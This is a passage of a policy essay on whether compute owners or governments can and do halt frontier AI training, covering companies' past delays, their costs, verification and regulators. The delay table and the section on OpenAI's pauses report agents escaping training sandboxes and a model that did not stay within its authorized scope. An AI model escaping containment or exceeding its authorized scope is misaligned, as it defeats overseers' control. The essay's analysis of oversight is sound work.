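Like the hardwired pause, any limit on training alone leaves developers free to get more out of existing models by running them on more chips. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and an automatic test recognizes a correct solution. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

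1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

Real attempts are less independent than this, and many questions have no automatic test, so the gain is usually smaller. A holder of compute could prevent this kind of scaling by refusing access to the chips.

Providers have trouble knowing when to refuse, and internal deployment is the decision they are worst placed to notice. A provider may be able to see that a customer is running inference and how much, but not what the model is writing. A developer's model might be answering customers in one building and designing its own successor in another, and the two would look much alike from outside. Telling them apart requires the developer's own records, such as the job logs in Larsen and Dean's plan.

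### What a holder of compute can stop

The answer depends on which of the four scaling decisions is at issue and on whether one company acts alone or a government can give orders to every large holder.

| Decision | One company that rents out chips | A government, or several together, with power over all large holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build more capacity | Can stop its own building, but rivals may buy the chips | Can stop it for as long as the order lasts |
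| Train a frontier model | Can delay a customer by weeks or months | Can stop it for years, as long as the training needs a large cluster |
| Use a model internally | Can withdraw its chips, but can't easily tell what the model is doing | Can stop it if inspectors see the developer's records |
| Release a model | Can stop sales from its own machines | Can stop large-scale sales, but can't recall published weights |

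A company that both owns and uses its chips has more power over its own models. Google, for example, could immediately stop DeepMind's next training run, but it could not stop OpenAI's.

A single provider could delay a developer by weeks or months by withdrawing its chips. If SpaceX withdrew Colossus 1, Anthropic would lose about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of Anthropic's compute, counting only Colossus 1 and what it was using at the end of 2025, and less if it has obtained other chips since. If Anthropic's remaining compute grew as fast as the world's, it would make up the loss in about ten weeks. At that rate, a developer that lost half its compute would need about seven months. Either recovery could take longer if no one had chips to spare, or if the provider withdrew its chips in the middle of a training run, since Cruzes rates training as the hardest kind of AI work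 to move.

A government with power over all the large holders can do far more, but its control over any particular level of ability runs out. Suppose a certain dangerous model would take 100 times as much compute as the law allows. If efficiency triples each year, developers can build it legally after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and after about 2.6 years if efficiency grows sixfold. If the model needs only five times the legal limit, the delay is about 18 months at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. The government could extend it by lowering the limit every year, until the limit reached training runs too small to find.

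## Whether owners or public bodies hold back when they should

A company or government that can stop a training run may still choose not to. Neither companies nor governments have a long record of restraint, but the same four questions apply to both: what prompted the restraint, what they gave up, who could check it, and whether it lasted.

### A withdrawn promise and seven delays

Anthropic once promised, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in 2023, to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes how the policy worked for releases. Anthropic gave each model a safety level based on factors such as how much the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A higher level required stronger protection, and if the company couldn't provide it in time, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

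Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it no longer has to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Four weeks earlier, according to a timeline in The Next Web, Amodei had published an essay calling AI a "serious civilisational challenge".

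The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic rarely has a lead. Amodei himself puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so a promise that applies only to a company well ahead of the rest will seldom take effect.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have held back anyway, before and after that change.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
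| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude | Unsure of its safety, and unwilling to start a race | About six months |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It might help to make biological weapons | Almost a week |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | General release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public | About four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Two weeks |
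| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped a training sandbox | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | To protect the weights and improve alignment | At least six weeks |

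Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. Amodei described the 2022 delay at the Council on Foreign Relations. The dates for Mythos come from one of his posts, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a critic's blog. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What made the companies stop

OpenAI has paused more than once in response to security incidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used to test it. But reacting to incidents gives no protection if the first serious accident is also the worst.

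OpenAI has since tried to apply caution earlier in development. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that the company now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman admits that the older frameworks mostly dealt with finished models. But OpenAI still judges its own safety cases.

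Anthropic denies that an incident caused its latest delay. The release of Claude 3.7 is an even better example of a company being cautious without an accident to prompt it. Shortly before the launch, members of the safety team warned Amodei about the model. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, but the delay was short, and nobody knows what he would have done if the tests had needed six months.

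Amodei goes further in his November essay, where he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this or why he would then stop. The objection is fair, because a company can always read a failed safety test as a reason to do more safety research, and do that research while it builds the next model.

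### What holding back cost

Delaying a release is expensive for a company that depends on new models for revenue. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. Amodei says releasing the first Claude late had real commercial consequences, because Anthropic gave up the chance to release it before ChatGPT, and he believes the company lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back.

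Some of what the companies give up for safety is easier to see in their internal operations. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic now requires the most sensitive models to run on clusters that few employees can access. Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects for a security drive.

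These expenses are real, but they partly buy things a company would want anyway. Better protection of the weights keeps thieves from copying Anthropic's most valuable product. OpenAI may also have had a second motive. Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman discussed a coordinated pause with his staff in September, OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that aren't training can serve customers instead, so a developer loses less by pausing training when customers are waiting.

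Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day the essay came out, which is weak evidence that investors didn't treat the company's delay as a disaster. Tech Trenches notes that a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced index funds to buy. Investors had also known about the delay for a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus.

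How much did the delay slow Anthropic down? METR, whose evaluators worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set this against Amodei's calls for a slowdown. Suppose that all progress at Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, which leaves 46 working weeks in the year. At twice the old speed, the company would still make

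2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times as much progress in the year as it used to. At the low end of METR's range it would make 1.15 times as much, and at the high end about 2.7 times. Progress didn't stop completely either, because small-scale research continued. The delay is therefore a real sacrifice in a close race and, at the same time, much too short to cancel the recent acceleration.

### What shipped in the meantime

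In his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before it listed its shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both the pause in general releases and these updates, and does not present them as contradictory.

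A company can sell improved versions of models it has already trained while delaying its next big training run, so regular product releases may not show that it is still scaling up. But customers and investors notice products, and those arrived regularly. Tech Trenches calls the pattern suspicious but admits it can't prove that anyone planned it.

Rivals released models too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a hostile site whose dates are easy to check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's rush in its headline. A company that stops therefore has no assurance that others will stop as well, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. This doesn't make Google or Meta reckless, and Google might have examined each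 model with great care and found nothing wrong.

OpenAI has the same complaint. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If careful companies fall behind competitors every time they hold back, they will hold back less often or for shorter periods, even if nobody in them becomes less careful.

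### Who could check

Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date for pretraining. Outsiders may not see the run begin either. The company set the schedule, changed it, and will decide when its security is good enough. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. January is therefore a poor test, because if training starts then, outsiders won't know whether the company finished the work or ran out of patience.

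The 14-day wait is just as hard to verify. Anthropic may still use the new model for safety work during the wait, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions if Anthropic shared the records. METR's visit shows that outsiders can learn something useful inside a company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

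The prospectus is the best reason to believe in the delay. Although Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic, it accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic could be taken to court over a false statement to investors. So the most credible evidence of an owner's restraint exists because a government requires companies to tell investors the truth. If companies also had to report their safety pauses and their reasons for ending them, with penalties for lying, people would have much less need to take Amodei's word.

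Amodei would probably agree, since he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Governments that can say no

Public bodies have not used all their power to stop other people's models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model in the European market or have the developer withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

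No fine or withdrawal seems to have followed in the first four months. That could mean developers are complying because they fear the Commission, or that the Commission is reluctant to confront them. The powers are also better suited to controlling release than training, because they concern models that a company offers in Europe. Anthropic or Google could train a model in Indiana and use it internally to build a successor, with little to fear from the Commission until it wanted to sell either model to Europeans.

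An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers even when nothing has gone wrong, and an auditor has less reason than the company to find the results reassuring. Anthropic's delay lacks these safeguards. But an auditor can't order a company to stop, and the law is too new to judge by its results. Lotz notes that states, rather than the federal government, have led AI regulation in America so far.

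The federal government has acted abruptly at least once, when the Commerce Department's restriction took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. No company in the table withdrew a model it had already released. But the department does less well on the four questions. Its letter was private, so the public couldn't check its reasons, and Anthropic was releasing new versions of Fable by the autumn.

Public rules don't necessarily last longer than company promises. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order because a legislature has to vote to repeal it, whereas a company can drop its policy without a vote by anyone outside the company.

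When Anthropic delays a model, it loses sales, but when an agency delays one, neither the agency nor its officials lose anything. Officials may therefore be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for the benefits they delayed. Critics often say this of drug regulators who approve a medicine a year late, and a defender of owners can reasonably say it of AI regulators. But the criticism assumes that officials are afraid of disasters, and some are much more afraid of losing the race to develop AI.

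### Governments in a hurry

President Trump has consistently rejected calls to slow down. During a trip to Ireland in September, he said the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins." Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports the remark next to Altman's defense of a slower pace. Altman, the owner in this case, was asking for more caution than the elected president. The White House Accord that Trump signed with the companies two weeks later is voluntary, so it doesn't change the comparison.

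His reasoning is the same as Anthropic's when it withdrew its promise. Both fear that if they stop, a less careful rival will take the lead. A national government can remove that fear for American companies by stopping them all at once, but it then has the same fear about China that a company has about Google. Voters can replace Trump, though perhaps not until 2028, but they can't replace Amodei.

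China's government didn't hold back on construction. In 2022 it began a national program, Eastern Data, Western Computing, which steers data centers toward hubs with cheap land and power, many far inland. Local governments and companies then built much more than customers wanted. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese news outlets, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. That summer, Reuters' sources said such centers were using 20% to 30% of their capacity, and officials were planning a network to sell the surplus.

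Officials had reason to overbuild because their promotion often depends on visible growth in their region during a short term of office, and a data center is a large investment that shows up quickly in the statistics. Many of the new centers were also too far from customers. Remote sites are adequate for training, but demand was shifting toward running models, which companies prefer to do near their customers. A private investor who made the same mistake would have lost their own money, which is a good argument for leaving construction to owners.

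The figures are more than a year old, and demand for computing has grown a lot since. The program is evidence that planners can build too much, which is a different failure from training a model that is too dangerous, since idle chips don't train anything. Overbuilding might later lead to dangerous training if a government with unused chips decided to catch up quickly. American companies, with $3 trillion in future commitments, may be overbuilding too, but nobody will know for several years.

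### What the public says

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research center, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Together with November's votes against data centers, these polls make it hard for a company or a president to claim that the public is content with the present pace.

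Polls don't decide anything, partly because no law gives them force and partly because respondents don't have to choose which training run to stop. Suppose that of 100 people, 64 think AI is moving too fast. Thirty of them think so because new data centers are raising their electricity bills, 20 because they don't want chatbots in their children's school, and 14 because they are afraid of superintelligence. Although 64 is a clear majority, no particular way of slowing AI down has majority support. A cap on training compute might satisfy only the 14 who fear superintelligence.

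Poll respondents also don't have to give anything up. Someone may want slower AI and still be unwilling to wait an extra year for a treatment, and the people in Taiwan's online discussion changed their minds considerably after thinking about such drawbacks. And respondents who answer "too fast" haven't said who should slow AI down. They could be satisfied if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down voluntarily, and want Congress to step in only if the companies didn't.

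A legislature has to make these choices openly, and citizens can vote against its members afterwards. The polls are a good reason for it to start making them.

### Evidence that would favor one side

The record contains seven delays at two companies, and a few public powers that are mostly too recent to have been tested. Worse, it doesn't show how often a company should have held back but didn't. If a company stopped in seven of 20 situations where a careful person would have stopped, outsiders would see seven pauses. They would see the same seven if there had been only seven such situations and the company had stopped every time. Counting a regulator's refusals has the same problem.

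A pause can also be a mistake. The week that Anthropic spent on Claude 3.7 turned out to be unnecessary because the model was safe to release, but spending it was probably still the right decision given what the company knew. So comparing how often owners and public bodies stop isn't enough, because a public body that refused every model would stop most often and still have terrible judgment.

The case for letting owners decide would be much stronger if a company delayed a model before any accident, lost its lead to a rival as a result, and kept waiting. Outside evaluators would have to confirm the original schedule and agree that the danger was real. The evidence would be more convincing if it came from Google or SpaceXAI as well as Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on caution and may not be typical. If a company instead resumed training as soon as a competitor passed it,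 with its safety work unfinished, that would be strong evidence against letting owners decide.

The most convincing evidence in favor of public bodies would be a government stopping one of its own country's leading companies, even though this weakened the country's position against others, and publishing its reasons. The government would also have to approve safe models without long delays, and its limits would have to remain in force after a change of government. If the Commission used its new powers only against small or foreign companies, or if the US government stopped only companies that had annoyed the president, people would have good reason to prefer the owners' judgment.

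To collect better evidence without waiting for a crisis, the developer and a public agency could each write down, before each large training run, whether it should go ahead and what they expect to go wrong. They would do this separately and deposit their answers with a court. They would agree about most runs, but after a few years their disagreements would provide the first direct comparison of their judgment. For runs that went ahead, evaluators could check which predictions came true. Stopped runs would still be hard to judge because nobody would learn what the finished model could have done, although a similar model from another company might give a hint.
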